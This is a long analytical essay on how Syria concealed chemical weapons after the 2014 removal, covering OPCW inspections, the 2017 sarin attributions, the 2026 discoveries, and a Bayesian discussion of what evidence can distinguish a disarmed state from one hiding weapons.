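Officials carefully limited their claims when the last shipment left. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014) announced that 100 per cent of Syria's "declared" materials had left the country or been destroyed. Üzümcü (2014), in *OPCW announces final CW shipment out of Syria*, spoke of the chemicals "identified for removal". US Secretary of State Kerry (2014), in *Removal of Declared Chemical Materials from Syria*, said that "100 percent of the declared chemicals" were out.

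Four weeks later, in a television interview on 20 July, Kerry dropped the qualifier and said "we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out", according to PolitiFact. PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly True" at the time. It withdrew the rating after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, when Greenberg (2017) wrote in *Revisiting the Obama track record on Syria's chemical weapons* that events had "proved Kerry wrong".

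When the Cape Ray finished its work in August 2014, Obama and Kerry both issued written statements that described the stockpile as "declared". The White House's *Statement by the President on the Completion by the M/V Cape Ray* (2014) refers to Syria's "declared chemical weapons stockpile" and says that "serious questions remain" about omissions and discrepancies. Kerry (2014), in *Milestone in Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons Program*, raised the same questions and added that reports of chlorine attacks worried him. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency used "declared" in the first paragraph of its press release but not in the headline. According to the list of articles in Ryan (2014), the Washington Post's headline referred to the "declared" stockpile, whereas the New York Times reported that the arsenal was "fully destroyed".

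Officials therefore tended to use the word "declared" in formal statements about the operation but drop it when they summarised the operation or claimed credit for it. In his January 2014 State of the Union address, Obama said that Syria's chemical weapons "are being eliminated" (Townhall, 2017). Even the OPCW-UN Joint Mission credited itself on its website with overseeing the "elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme".

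The doubts were always public, and they grew. In February 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Syria had not declared all the elements of its programme. Two months later the State Department reported that Syria was violating the Convention and might still have chemical weapons. Both statements appear in a 2017 fact-check carried by VOA.

Yet in January 2017, days before leaving office, Obama told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that "Assad got rid of his chemical weapons". The interviewer, Steve Kroft, interrupted with "For a while." Obama then argued instead that eliminating even 90 or 95 per cent of the stockpile kept a lot of chemical weapons out of the wrong hands, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *Interview with Steve Kroft of CBS News "60 Minutes"* (2017). In an interview that MPR News (2017) published the next day, Rice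 made a qualified claim and an unqualified one within a few sentences. She first spoke of removing the weapons "that were known", then said that Syria had agreed to "verifiably give up its chemical weapons stockpile".

These remarks are harder to excuse than Kerry's in 2014, because Obama's government had since told Congress that Syria was in violation. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Tony Blinken, Obama's former deputy secretary of state, said, "We always knew we had not gotten everything" (Washington Examiner's *Obama official* (2017)). If so, Kerry should have known in July 2014 that "100 percent" was wrong. The doubts were in the full statements, but people who heard only the interviews got a false reassurance that the inspectors had never given.

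### Checking the declaration

In April 2014, while chemicals were still leaving Latakia, the OPCW's Director-General set up the Declaration Assessment Team to find out whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. The team checked Syria's statements against samples, documents and interviews with people who had worked in the programme.

The OPCW team assessing Syria's declaration made 25 trips to the country, held more than 150 technical meetings and 70 interviews, and collected more than 160 samples, according to OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*. It obtained only a little over 100 documents, very few for a four-decade programme. According to FPRI (2016), Syria said it had destroyed all the programme's records for fear they would fall into the wrong hands, and it did not let inspectors speak to senior officials. At least some records survived, since the government that replaced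 Assad's has handed over thousands of pages.

Even so, the team got Syria to acknowledge another production facility, four more research facilities, work on five more chemical agents, several thousand more munitions and significant amounts of additional agent. By October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times. The "100 percent" of June 2014 therefore referred to a list that was far from final.

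By late 2024 the team had opened 26 outstanding issues and resolved seven. The OPCW did not publish details of most of them, but some became known through leaks and its monthly reports.

Syria's own records showed that it had made more of some chemicals than it had declared. Al-Bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020) reports that Syria at one point explained the difference by saying it had used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard for research. Inspectors found this hard to believe, because research requires only tiny amounts. Syria also said it had converted 2,000 or more chemical shells to conventional use and then fired or destroyed them. The inspectors doubted this too, because the conversion would hardly have been worth the expense.

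Bad records could explain part of these gaps, as in Iraq's material balance, but Syria made its account less believable by disposing of evidence. It had agreed to keep the remains of some destroyed munitions and equipment for inspectors to study, but the remains disappeared. A military official later said he had sent them to a company that melted them down.

Other issues arose from samples, and Syria had more trouble explaining these. An underground site called al-Sayed, west of Homs, was supposedly an unfinished plant for mixing sarin and loading it into munitions. Inspectors found traces of sarin's main ingredients in the soil. Syrian officials first suggested that the contamination had come from second-hand equipment brought from other plants, or from the tyres of trucks. Later they said that a secret experiment ten years earlier, an attempt to combine sarin and VX in one warhead, had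 caused a large spill. They had no original documents about the experiment. The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible.

At Hafir 1, another underground site near Damascus, samples showed sarin in equipment for filling missile warheads, along with traces of VX precursors that Syria had not at first admitted using there. Al-Bab's accounts of both sites come from Colum Lynch, a Foreign Policy journalist who had seen a confidential report by the team.

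The OPCW's public reports describe an unnamed production facility that Syria declared had never been used to make chemical weapons or fill them with agent. The OPCW concluded from samples and other evidence that nerve agent had been produced or put into weapons there. It asked Syria to declare all the agent involved, but Syria denied that there was any. By 2024 the team had also opened two issues about possible full-scale production at two declared sites.

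In late 2020 inspectors sampled several large containers and found a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared producing. They considered Syria's explanation insufficient and opened another issue, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021).

The samples were much stronger evidence than the numerical gaps, because bad records could explain the gaps but not sarin ingredients in the ground. But a trace does not show how much agent there was, and it often does not show when the agent was made. The soil at al-Sayed was good evidence that Syria's declaration was inaccurate, but it did not show that Syria still had sarin in 2014.

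### Why nobody demanded a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But by the time Assad fell in December 2024, no government had ever demanded a challenge inspection, in Syria or anywhere else.

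In Syria, a challenge inspection would have added little to the inspectors' legal powers, since they already had the right to enter any site. A government with a good tip could pass it on to them without formally accusing Syria.

A challenge inspection would also have required a location. If inspectors had chosen the wrong building, or Syria had emptied the right one before they arrived, Syria could have cited the result as evidence of its innocence. A government with only general suspicions risked more from a failed inspection than from letting the Declaration Assessment Team keep asking questions. This explanation of governments' restraint is an inference from the rules and incentives, not from their own accounts.

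Legal powers did not guarantee access either. In April 2021 the OPCW proposed another round of talks in Damascus, and Syria took three and a half months to reply. It then refused a visa to one of the team's experts, who had visited Syria many times over the previous seven years. The OPCW replied that Syria had no right to choose the team's experts, and it refused to send the team without this one. According to Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemicals Stockpile Declaration Still Incomplete*, the team had held 24 rounds of consultations by early 2021. It held only four more before Assad fell. Syria could have obstructed a challenge inspection in much the same way, though that would have defied the Convention more openly.

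Some evidence also disappeared while the OPCW waited. In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack on a former production facility had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the 2018 chemical attack in the town of Douma. Inspectors had examined the cylinders in November 2020 at a site 60 kilometres away. The OPCW asked how they had got to the production facility, and had received no answer more than three years later.

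### The case for the deal

The deal's defenders mostly argue that it was worth making even though Syria cheated. Blinken said that without it, Syria would be "awash in chemical weapons", according to Mediaite's *Obama Officials Say They ‘Always Knew’ Assad Didn’t Relinquish All His Chemical*. The operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemicals, which Kimball calls the "vast majority" of the arsenal, while the government was losing territory and jihadist groups were gaining it. Investigators later attributed three mustard attacks in Syria to Islamic State, so it was realistic to fear that such groups would use chemical weapons if they had them.

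Rice argued that force would never have removed the weapons. She had a point, since Obama's planned strikes were meant to punish and deter Assad, and bombing a chemical depot can spread its contents or leave them for looters. In December 2024, after airstrikes on Syrian military sites, the OPCW warned that such strikes could cause contamination, destroy evidence and lead to the loss of dangerous chemicals. Nobody can know whether Obama's strikes would have deterred later attacks.

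Obama's figure of 90 or 95 per cent is less certain, because nobody knew how large Syria's stockpile was. Syria would have kept about 70 tonnes if the 1,308 tonnes was 95 per cent of the stockpile, and about 145 tonnes if it was 90 per cent. Either amount would be enough for many attacks. The deal also did little about chlorine, which Syria could legally keep for ordinary uses such as treating water. UN investigators documented at least 13 apparent chlorine attacks between June 2014 and January 2017.

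The deal greatly reduced the amount of chemical agent that Assad could use or lose control of, but it did not remove the ability to carry out chemical attacks. A tougher negotiator might have insisted on a complete declaration before calling the operation a success. But it would have been a mistake to insist on one before moving any chemicals, because inspectors still had 19 issues open ten years later, and the 1,300 tonnes could have stayed in a war zone all that time.

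## How did it come out that Syria had kept chemical weapons?

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. The last of Syria's declared chemicals had left the country less than three years earlier. Before the attack, the case against Syria's declaration had rested on inconsistent accounts and samples that were hard to explain. Investigators now had evidence that Syrian aircraft had dropped a weapon Syria was not supposed to have. Inspectors did not see a large hidden cache until May 2026, when the government that had hidden it was no longer in power.

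### Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun

Ltamenah, a town near Hama, was attacked on 24, 25 and 30 March, days before the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Investigators had to find out whether someone had used a chemical weapon and, if so, who. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had a mandate to answer only the first question.

The mission established fairly easily that a chemical weapon had been used at Khan Shaykhun. It concluded that sarin or something very like it had poisoned a large number of people, and that only its use as a weapon could explain this. OPCW (2017) noted that nobody disputed the use of sarin and that the Syrian government had itself supplied materials as evidence. The mission had less evidence at Ltamenah. In November 2017 it reported that sarin had "more than likely" been used there on 30 March, based on sarin in samples that reportedly came from the site, patients whose symptoms fitted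 sarin poisoning, and munition parts consistent with a chemical weapon.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN Security Council had created in 2015 and the UN and the OPCW ran together, investigated who had attacked Khan Shaykhun. It could not compel anyone to talk or hand over documents. For this case and one other, its staff interviewed more than 30 people, including residents, doctors, rescue workers, rebel commanders, Syrian officials and personnel from Shayrat, a government air base. The Mechanism's head, Edmond Mulet, told the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017) that they had also collected 2,247 photographs and 1,284 video files. They watched for circular reporting, in which several sources seem to confirm a claim but all got it from the same place.

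Two witnesses had filmed plumes rising over the town. Forensic institutes found no sign that anyone had altered the footage and established that it was filmed between 6.42 and 6.52 in the morning. Aircraft could be heard in the background. According to several sources, including the Syrian government, Syrian military aircraft were very close to the town between 6.30 and 7. Satellite images showed that the crater from which the sarin spread had appeared on 4 April.

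A laboratory study linked the sarin to Syria's old stockpile. In 2014 OPCW inspectors had taken samples of the chemicals Syria was giving up. The Mechanism had OPCW-designated laboratories compare some of these with samples from Khan Shaykhun, and the Khan Shaykhun samples matched a sarin precursor from the Syrian stock. This method can show that two samples probably have the same origin, but not who held the material at a particular time. The comparison was possible only because inspectors had taken samples during the removal operation.

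The match could mean that Syria had kept some of the precursor, that it had made more in the same way, or that somebody had stolen some. The evidence about aircraft counts heavily against theft, because no rebel group had an air force. On 26 October 2017 the Mechanism reported that Syria was "responsible for the release of sarin", according to The Wire. But Mulet acknowledged that his team could not be certain what type of aircraft had dropped the bomb or whether it had taken off from Shayrat.

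The same report blamed Islamic State for a mustard attack on the village of Umm Hawsh in 2016. The Mechanism's earlier findings, listed in SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*, include three chlorine attacks by the Syrian government and another mustard attack by a non-state group. An inquiry meant only to build a case against the Syrian government would have had little reason to investigate the mustard attacks.

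### Why sarin mattered more than chlorine

Investigators had been blaming the government for chlorine attacks since 2016, but those attacks did not show that Syria had left anything out of its 2013 declaration. Syria could legally own chlorine, and although dropping it on people broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, an army could do that with an ordinary industrial cylinder.

Sarin has no everyday use, and every sarin precursor that Syria had declared was supposed to have left the country or been destroyed by 2014. If Syrian aircraft dropped sarin in 2017, Syria had either kept some of its old programme or made new sarin since. New production would have broken the Convention's ban, though Syria's original list of chemicals could in theory still have been complete. The laboratory match fits a hidden remnant of the old programme well, but it does not exclude new production by the old method.

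The OPCW's Executive Council later drew the same conclusion. It took the use of these weapons as direct proof that Syria had not declared its whole programme, as the head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026).

The attacks showed much less about the amount Syria had kept. It could have carried out the attack on Khan Shaykhun whether it had ten tonnes of precursor left or only a few hundred kilograms.

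### The Syrian and Russian objections

Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used chemical weapons, as L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts. Syria accepted that there had been sarin at Khan Shaykhun, so it needed another explanation for how the sarin got there. One explanation was that the government's enemies had staged the attack.

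The Mechanism examined eight scenarios, some of them put forward by governments, including the possibility that the attack was staged. The experts who studied the crater could not rule out a cause other than an aerial bomb. Mulet told the Council that the investigation had also found some irregularities and inconsistencies, which an annex to the report described. But he said his team had found nothing to prove staging, "and when I say nothing, I mean nothing". The plotters would have needed a precursor that matched the government's own, and they would have had to release the sarin while government aircraft were overhead and kill about 100 people in a town their own side held. Staging is possible, but there is no good evidence for it, and Syria would still have had to explain how rebels had obtained the precursor.

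Russia complained that the investigators had never gone to Khan Shaykhun. In the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), the three-member panel that led the inquiry agreed that a visit would have been useful, but thought it was becoming less so with time. Someone had disturbed the crater after the attack and later filled it with concrete. The Nusrah Front, a UN-listed terrorist organisation, controlled the town, which was under artillery fire and air strikes. The panel also worried that a visit could endanger people who had talked to it.

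This was a weakness, because investigators who arrive late and work from other people's samples have to trust whoever collected them. It matters less here because the OPCW had obtained samples from both the Syrian government and non-governmental organisations, which had opposite interests.

The investigators did go to Shayrat and checked logbooks and flight records, but they took no samples, and Russia also objected to that. Mulet replied that the base covered about ten square kilometres. If a single chemical bomb had passed through, there was little chance of finding a trace without knowing where to look. Finding nothing would therefore have been almost no evidence of innocence. Still, by not sampling, the Mechanism gave up a small chance of finding very strong evidence of guilt.

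Some people also asked what motive Syria could have had. The panel declined to speculate and kept to technical questions. That was sensible for an inquiry into who dropped a bomb, but it didn't explain why a government would risk so much for a single attack on a town.

Russia was still objecting nine years later. In September 2026, its representative told the Security Council that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and that Islamic State had the skills to make chemical weapons, according to the United Nations transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Both points are true, and the Joint Mechanism had blamed Islamic State for mustard attacks, but neither point explains the aircraft over Khan Shaykhun.

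At the same meeting, China argued that the Convention gave the OPCW no authority to decide who had carried out an attack. This does not affect the evidence. If the OPCW had accepted the argument, no international body would have had the job of naming the attackers after 2017, because by then Russia had closed down the one the Security Council had created.

### Air strikes, vetoes and a deadline

Within days of the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States, without waiting for an investigation, fired missiles at Shayrat, the base it said the aircraft had used. Six months later the Joint Mechanism still could not confirm that the aircraft had used that base. Washington may have been right, since intelligence agencies do not share everything they know, but outsiders had to take its word. In April 2018, after the chlorine attack on Douma, the United States struck again, this time with Britain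 and France. The strikes punished Syria for using chemical weapons, but they gave inspectors no new information about what it still had.

Russia vetoed a renewal of the Joint Mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. It vetoed two more renewal attempts in November, and the Mechanism then shut down.

Governments that wanted the investigations to continue turned to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its Conference of the States Parties, where every member state has a vote, told the OPCW to start identifying perpetrators. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team for attacks that the Joint Mechanism had not reported on, including those on Ltamenah. Like the Joint Mechanism, the team used interviews, munition remnants and a comparison with Syria's declared stock. In April 2020 it found reasonable grounds to believe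 that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of the three Ltamenah attacks and chlorine in the other, which hit the town's hospital.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and far below the "100 per cent proven" that Lavrov had asked for in 2013. But with the Ltamenah finding, two bodies had concluded, in separate cases, that Syrian government forces had used sarin, in attacks within the same two weeks.

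On 9 July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah. Syria also had to declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin, sarin precursors and any chlorine it did not hold for a permitted purpose, and to resolve every outstanding issue about its original declaration. It had done none of these things when the 90 days ended.

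The demands were reasonable, but a guilty government had little reason to meet them. Assad's government denied the Ltamenah attacks, so it could not begin to meet the first demand without admitting to a war crime. Iraqi officials had faced a milder form of this problem in the early 1990s, when each honest answer exposed an earlier lie. The third demand, to settle every question about a programme more than forty years old, would have been hard for any government, because a single missing file could keep a question open.

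In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council, and hold office in either. Syria remained a member with all its duties, and it could still attend meetings and submit documents. No other member state had received this punishment, according to Newsday (2026). The Conference would lift the suspension once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed everything on the 2020 list.

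By then four years had passed since the attacks. Iraq, which had almost no weapons left, had lived under a trade ban for over a decade because it could not prove that they were gone. Syria lost its votes in the OPCW for dropping sarin on civilians. It was also under Western sanctions, but mostly for other reasons. The difference came mainly from Russia's veto, which protected Syria from Security Council penalties even though the evidence against Syria was much stronger.

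### What the new government let inspectors see

Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria's legal obligations stayed the same, but the new authorities, under President Ahmed al-Sharaa, had no reason to protect Assad's secrets and promised to cooperate. The OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began visiting sites in March.

Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected more than 100 others. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, and they thought Syria might have been required to declare at least four of them. If the rest were similar, about a fifth of the suspected locations, or some 20 sites, should have been declared. That estimate is probably too high, because inspectors tend to visit the most promising places first. But the count of four could rise as more results come in. In March it was two, according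 to the briefing in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

At one site, inspectors found decaying barrels under the soil. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and the substance it breaks down into. The OPCW reported that four more samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. It did not name either agent or say how much there was.

The new government also gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, holding over 7,500 pages, in March. By June the total had passed 60,000 pages, whereas the Declaration Assessment Team had obtained little more than 100 documents in ten years. Inspectors could also interview experts from the old programme.

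Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Reuters that the country had detained 18 people on suspicion of involvement in the chemical weapons programme, according to al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026). They may include some of the programme's former officials. The arrests could help complete the declaration if suspects trade information for leniency, but a suspect who expects a trial also has good reason to say nothing about a store that nobody has found.

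The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 interrupted the work. The OPCW's staff left Syria on 17 March and started returning in April, once the region was safer.

### The finds of May 2026

At the start of May a team went to several high-priority places along the northern coast and in central Syria, none of which Assad's government had declared. It found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

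UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack. The American representative later told the Security Council that the rockets were Volcanoes and the aerial bombs were M4000s, similar to the kind used at Khan Shaykhun.

The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2026) argued that the finds physically confirmed what the OPCW had gradually established from 2014 on, that Assad had hidden weapons. This seems right. By 2017 a careful reader of the OPCW's reports would already have thought it very likely that some weapons remained hidden. But the earlier evidence consisted of traces in soil, mismatched figures and samples from attack sites, which a government with a patient ally could keep disputing. Bombs that inspectors have photographed, counted and locked up are harder to dispute.

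Russia still disputed this. Its representative asked how the OPCW could decide so quickly whose weapons these were, and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". The objection is serious because al-Sharaa founded the Nusrah Front, which held Khan Shaykhun in 2017, so his government has a strong reason to want Assad blamed. But the Joint Mechanism had reached its conclusions seven years before he took power, and OPCW inspectors examined the finds of 2026. The documents found with the munitions should also make it possible to check where the munitions came from.

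On 15 June Syria amended its declaration. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty chemical munitions, and two sites, at Al-Qutayfah and in Homs, where it was storing the new finds. The Executive Council approved a plan in July to destroy the empty munitions at Al-Qutayfah. In August inspectors went there, confirmed that the stock matched the amended declaration, and watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) called this the first such destruction since 2014.

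All 42 bombs were empty. The Convention counts an unfilled chemical bomb as a chemical weapon, since an army can fill it later, so the bombs prove that Assad's declaration was incomplete. They don't show how much chemical agent, if any, he still had when he lost power.

In September, Denmark's representative told the Security Council that the Syrian military had found more precursors and materials since June. On 23 November, Raed al-Saleh, Syria's minister for emergencies and disaster management, told the OPCW's annual conference that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, and displayed a piece of it. Shatta (2026) reported in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, published by Syria's state news agency, that inspections had turned up more weapons and equipment missing from the old declaration, but gave no quantities.

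### Evidence that disappeared

Some of what Assad left behind was gone before inspectors could record it. After he fell in December 2024, Israel bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said it had attacked "the residual chemical weapons capabilities" and other arms to keep them from radicals, Arms Control Today reported. The fear was understandable, since nobody yet knew how the new rulers would behave. But the strikes also risked destroying evidence of what the sites had held, as coalition bombing had done in Iraq in 1991. Syria's representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that Israeli attacks had also forced inspectors to cancel visits and at times stopped their work completely.

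The new government lost evidence too. Early in 2026 it emerged that 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site in the Aleppo area that the OPCW had visited in late January. The Syrian army opened an investigation and passed on its preliminary findings, which the OPCW has not made public. In September China's representative referred to the "unauthorized destruction" of steel cylinders suspected of being chemical weapons, and urged Syria to keep officials not involved in the work away from such material.

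If someone did destroy the cylinders, this repeated Iraq's unilateral destruction on a small scale, apparently by accident. Nobody seems to suspect al-Sharaa's government of hiding them. Even so, inspectors may never be able to determine what the cylinders contained, just as earlier inspectors could not determine how many bombs Iraq had melted down. A cooperative government can lose track of 75 cylinders because a local unit does not know what it is guarding, or wants the space. Two months before the visit, the OPCW had sent its members a list of what Syria lacked for this work, including staff trained to prevent breaks in the chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence and when.

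The OPCW has to weigh this danger against the danger of leaving old munitions in place. In October 2025 its Executive Council adopted *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), which allows Syria in exceptional cases to destroy weapons quickly where they are found. The OPCW must still verify the destruction and preserve evidence of past attacks. Russia thinks the decision sets a dangerous precedent. Abdulghany supports the work but wants inspectors to document each site and keep samples before anything is destroyed, so that prosecutors can use them later. The decision tries to provide for this, but whether it works will depend on how well a small Syrian staff can follow the procedure at dozens of sites, some full of unexploded shells.

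### Rights restored before the account was complete

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could recover its rights only by completing all three measures on the 2020 list. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of them, but the Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July.

Member states had changed the rule in November 2025, when the Conference authorised the Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" and stated that this would set no precedent. Qatar then drafted the decision of July 2026, 66 other countries co-sponsored it, and the Council adopted it by consensus, with Russia and China agreeing. DW reported that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. The Council rewarded Syria for cooperating, although nobody claimed that its declaration was now complete.

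There is a good case for restoring Syria's rights without insisting on the full list. Governments had suspended them in order to punish Assad and push him into complying, and he was gone. His successors had opened sites, handed over records and reported finds that embarrassed the Syrian state. If the OPCW had insisted on the full list, it would have treated them like the people they had overthrown, and they might have concluded, much as Saddam did in the 1990s, that honesty brought no reward. The OPCW also gave up little, because Syria regained its votes and the right to hold office but kept the same duties to declare, admit inspectors and destroy what it finds.

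The case against restoring Syria's rights is that the OPCW gave up the only penalty it had imposed while most of the questions were still open. Cooperation is good evidence of what a government intends, but much weaker evidence of what exists in the country. Al-Sharaa's officials can give inspectors access only to what they know about. Outsiders may also take the restored rights as confirmation that Syria has no chemical weapons left, much as they took "100 percent" in 2014. Britain's representative seemed to have this in mind in September, when she called the decision "an important step, not the end of the task".

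The Council was probably right, mainly because the old standard may have been impossible to meet. Katoub, whose job is to get Syria's declaration finished, told Arms Control Today that he does not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". He blamed this partly on the Israeli air strikes and the wider conflict in the region. If he is right, a penalty that lasted until the declaration was complete would never have ended, however honest Syria's government was.

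### Nineteen questions

In September 2026, 19 of the 26 outstanding issues about Syria's declaration were still open, according to several members of the Security Council, the same number as in October 2024, two months before Assad fell. Inspectors had closed no more issues in almost two years of access, even with at least 32 visits, tens of thousands of pages of records and a cache of weapons.

Part of the reason is surely that the OPCW needs more time. It was still analysing samples and scanning documents in May, and it has promised to report the results. New finds, such as an undeclared production facility, also raise new questions before they answer old ones. But inspectors can learn almost nothing from the 42 empty bombs about the agents and munitions that Assad's government said it had used up or destroyed before 2013. They will need a record or a reliable witness to check each of those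 claims, and for some there may be neither.

Nobody, including the Syrian government, can yet say how much undeclared chemical agent is left in the country. In 2014 the people who knew most about Syria's weapons were lying about them. Their successors seem willing to tell the truth, but they first have to learn it from damaged sites, incomplete files and former officials who may go to prison for what they say.

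## What evidence can tell a disarmed state from one that is hiding weapons?

A state with hidden weapons and a state without them could each have gaps in its accounts, and each could ship out all the chemicals it had declared, so neither is good evidence of whether a state has disarmed. Yet in 2003 many governments took the gaps in Iraq's accounts as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2014 many people took the removal of Syria's declared chemicals as a sign that it had none left.

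An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, gives the size of the effect. The rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the chance of the observation if that possibility is true, then divides each product by the sum of the two products. The ratio between the two chances, known as the likelihood ratio, determines how much the observation shifts the odds. If this ratio is close to one, the observation should hardly change anyone's mind.

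### Two observations that settled little

In an illustration with invented numbers, an analyst initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons. She puts the probability of gaps in its accounts at 95 per cent if it does, and at 90 per cent if it destroyed the weapons without keeping records. Inspectors then report gaps. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hidden weapons is now (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

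The Syrian illustration uses the same reasoning, but with reassuring evidence. An analyst starts at 50 per cent that Syria's declaration is only partial. She gives the smooth removal of the declared stock a probability of 0.90 if the declaration is partial and 0.95 if it is full. After the removal, the probability that Syria has left something out is 0.45 divided by 0.925, or about 49 per cent. The operation was well worth doing, but it gave her almost no evidence about whether Syria had undeclared weapons.

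The Iraqi example arguably goes too far in assuming that if Iraq destroyed its weapons, it did so without records. An analyst who thought that a disarmed state would leave gaps in its records only half the time should be about 66 per cent confident that Iraq still had weapons. To be 90 per cent confident, she would have to believe that a disarmed state had only about a one-in-ten chance of leaving such gaps. The disagreement in 2003 should therefore have been largely about how often honest governments lose track of what they have destroyed, but hardly anyone asked about this.

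A long list of gaps is also weaker evidence than it looks. UNMOVIC had 29 clusters of unresolved issues. If each were independent and as weak as the evidence in the example, together they would raise the probability of hidden weapons from 50 per cent to about 83. But many of them had a common cause, Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991. An analyst who allows for the chance that Iraq destroyed weapons without proper records should expect gaps for bombs, VX and anthrax alike, so the later gaps add little to the first.

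### Observations that can separate the two

Evidence can tell a disarmed state from one that is hiding weapons if one would produce it and the other probably would not. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, gives an example from his time as an IAEA inspector. In 2002 informants claimed that Iraq had replaced the generators in an underground power station near Mosul with nuclear equipment. Inspectors could not enter the country, but only a working station would pump cold water from the bottom of a reservoir up to a hilltop pool. A heat-sensing satellite showed that the pool was as cold as the water leaving the dam, while the summer sun had warmed the surface of the reservoir. The station was evidently still making electricity.

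Inspectors also sampled Iraq's waterways for signs of secret plutonium production and found none. This was useful evidence because production would probably have left traces in the water. In early 2003 they copied the computer drives of Baghdad trading companies whose purchases the press had called suspicious. Some magnets supposedly meant for centrifuges turned out to be for loudspeakers. The companies had kept these files for business and did not expect the search, so they had little chance to prepare a false set. The inspectors left a second, sealed copy with the Iraqis so that either side could detect tampering.

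Tests can also give false positives. Several environmental samples from Iraq contained suspicious traces that had come from contamination at the IAEA, and the results led to false accusations. A positive result is strong evidence only if the laboratory rarely gets one by mistake. Some claims are nearly impossible to test. In 1992, informants reported that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in graveyards, but did not say which ones. Inspectors thought the story technically implausible and did not dig, and UNSCOM's critics cited it for years as a lead that nobody had followed up.

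Inspectors who find one undeclared chemical bomb have proved a state's declaration incomplete. No single discovery can prove it complete, so a state that has told the truth has to rely on many observations, each of which would have been somewhat less likely if it were hiding something.

### How much suspicion is enough to act on?

Even good evidence usually leaves some doubt, so a government has to decide how much doubt it can accept. Let p be the probability that a state still has weapons, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a false reassurance. If the government acts against the state, it makes a mistake only if the state has disarmed, so the expected harm is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected harm is pM. Acting is better when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M).

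If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false reassurance is nine times as costly as a false alarm, it is 10 per cent, and if the false alarm is nine times as costly, it is 90. (Debs and Monteiro's threshold for war, c/L, is the same rule, with F equal to c and M equal to L − c.)

The threshold expresses the burden of proof as a number. Suppose everyone starts with a 50 per cent probability that the state is armed. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the accused state has to produce evidence at least nine times as likely from a disarmed state as from an armed one. With a threshold of 90 per cent, its accusers need evidence at least nine times as likely from an armed state as from a disarmed one. In the examples above, the likelihood ratio was about 1.06 for both Iraq's gaps and Syria's shipments. Neither could have met either burden, so a government following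 this rule would have acted the same way before and after learning of them.

The rule seems to justify war on slight suspicion. Many countries have a chemical industry and a secretive army, and a nervous government could estimate a 10 per cent chance that one of them is hiding weapons without any specific evidence.

Part of the answer is that a mistaken war does a great deal of harm. That harm includes deaths in the country under attack and whatever follows the fall of its government, as well as the attacker's own losses. A government that counts only its own soldiers will set F much too low.

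The threshold also depends on which action the government is considering. Suppose the harm from a needless round of inspections is 1, from a needless war 100 and from a false reassurance 50, and assume for simplicity that either action would prevent the harm from hidden weapons. Inspections then make sense when the probability of hidden weapons is above about 2 per cent, and war only when it is above about 67 per cent, so even a slight suspicion is a good reason to inspect. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which is valuable when more evidence is on its way. In March 2003, Blix thought inspectors needed months rather than years to complete the main remaining tasks.

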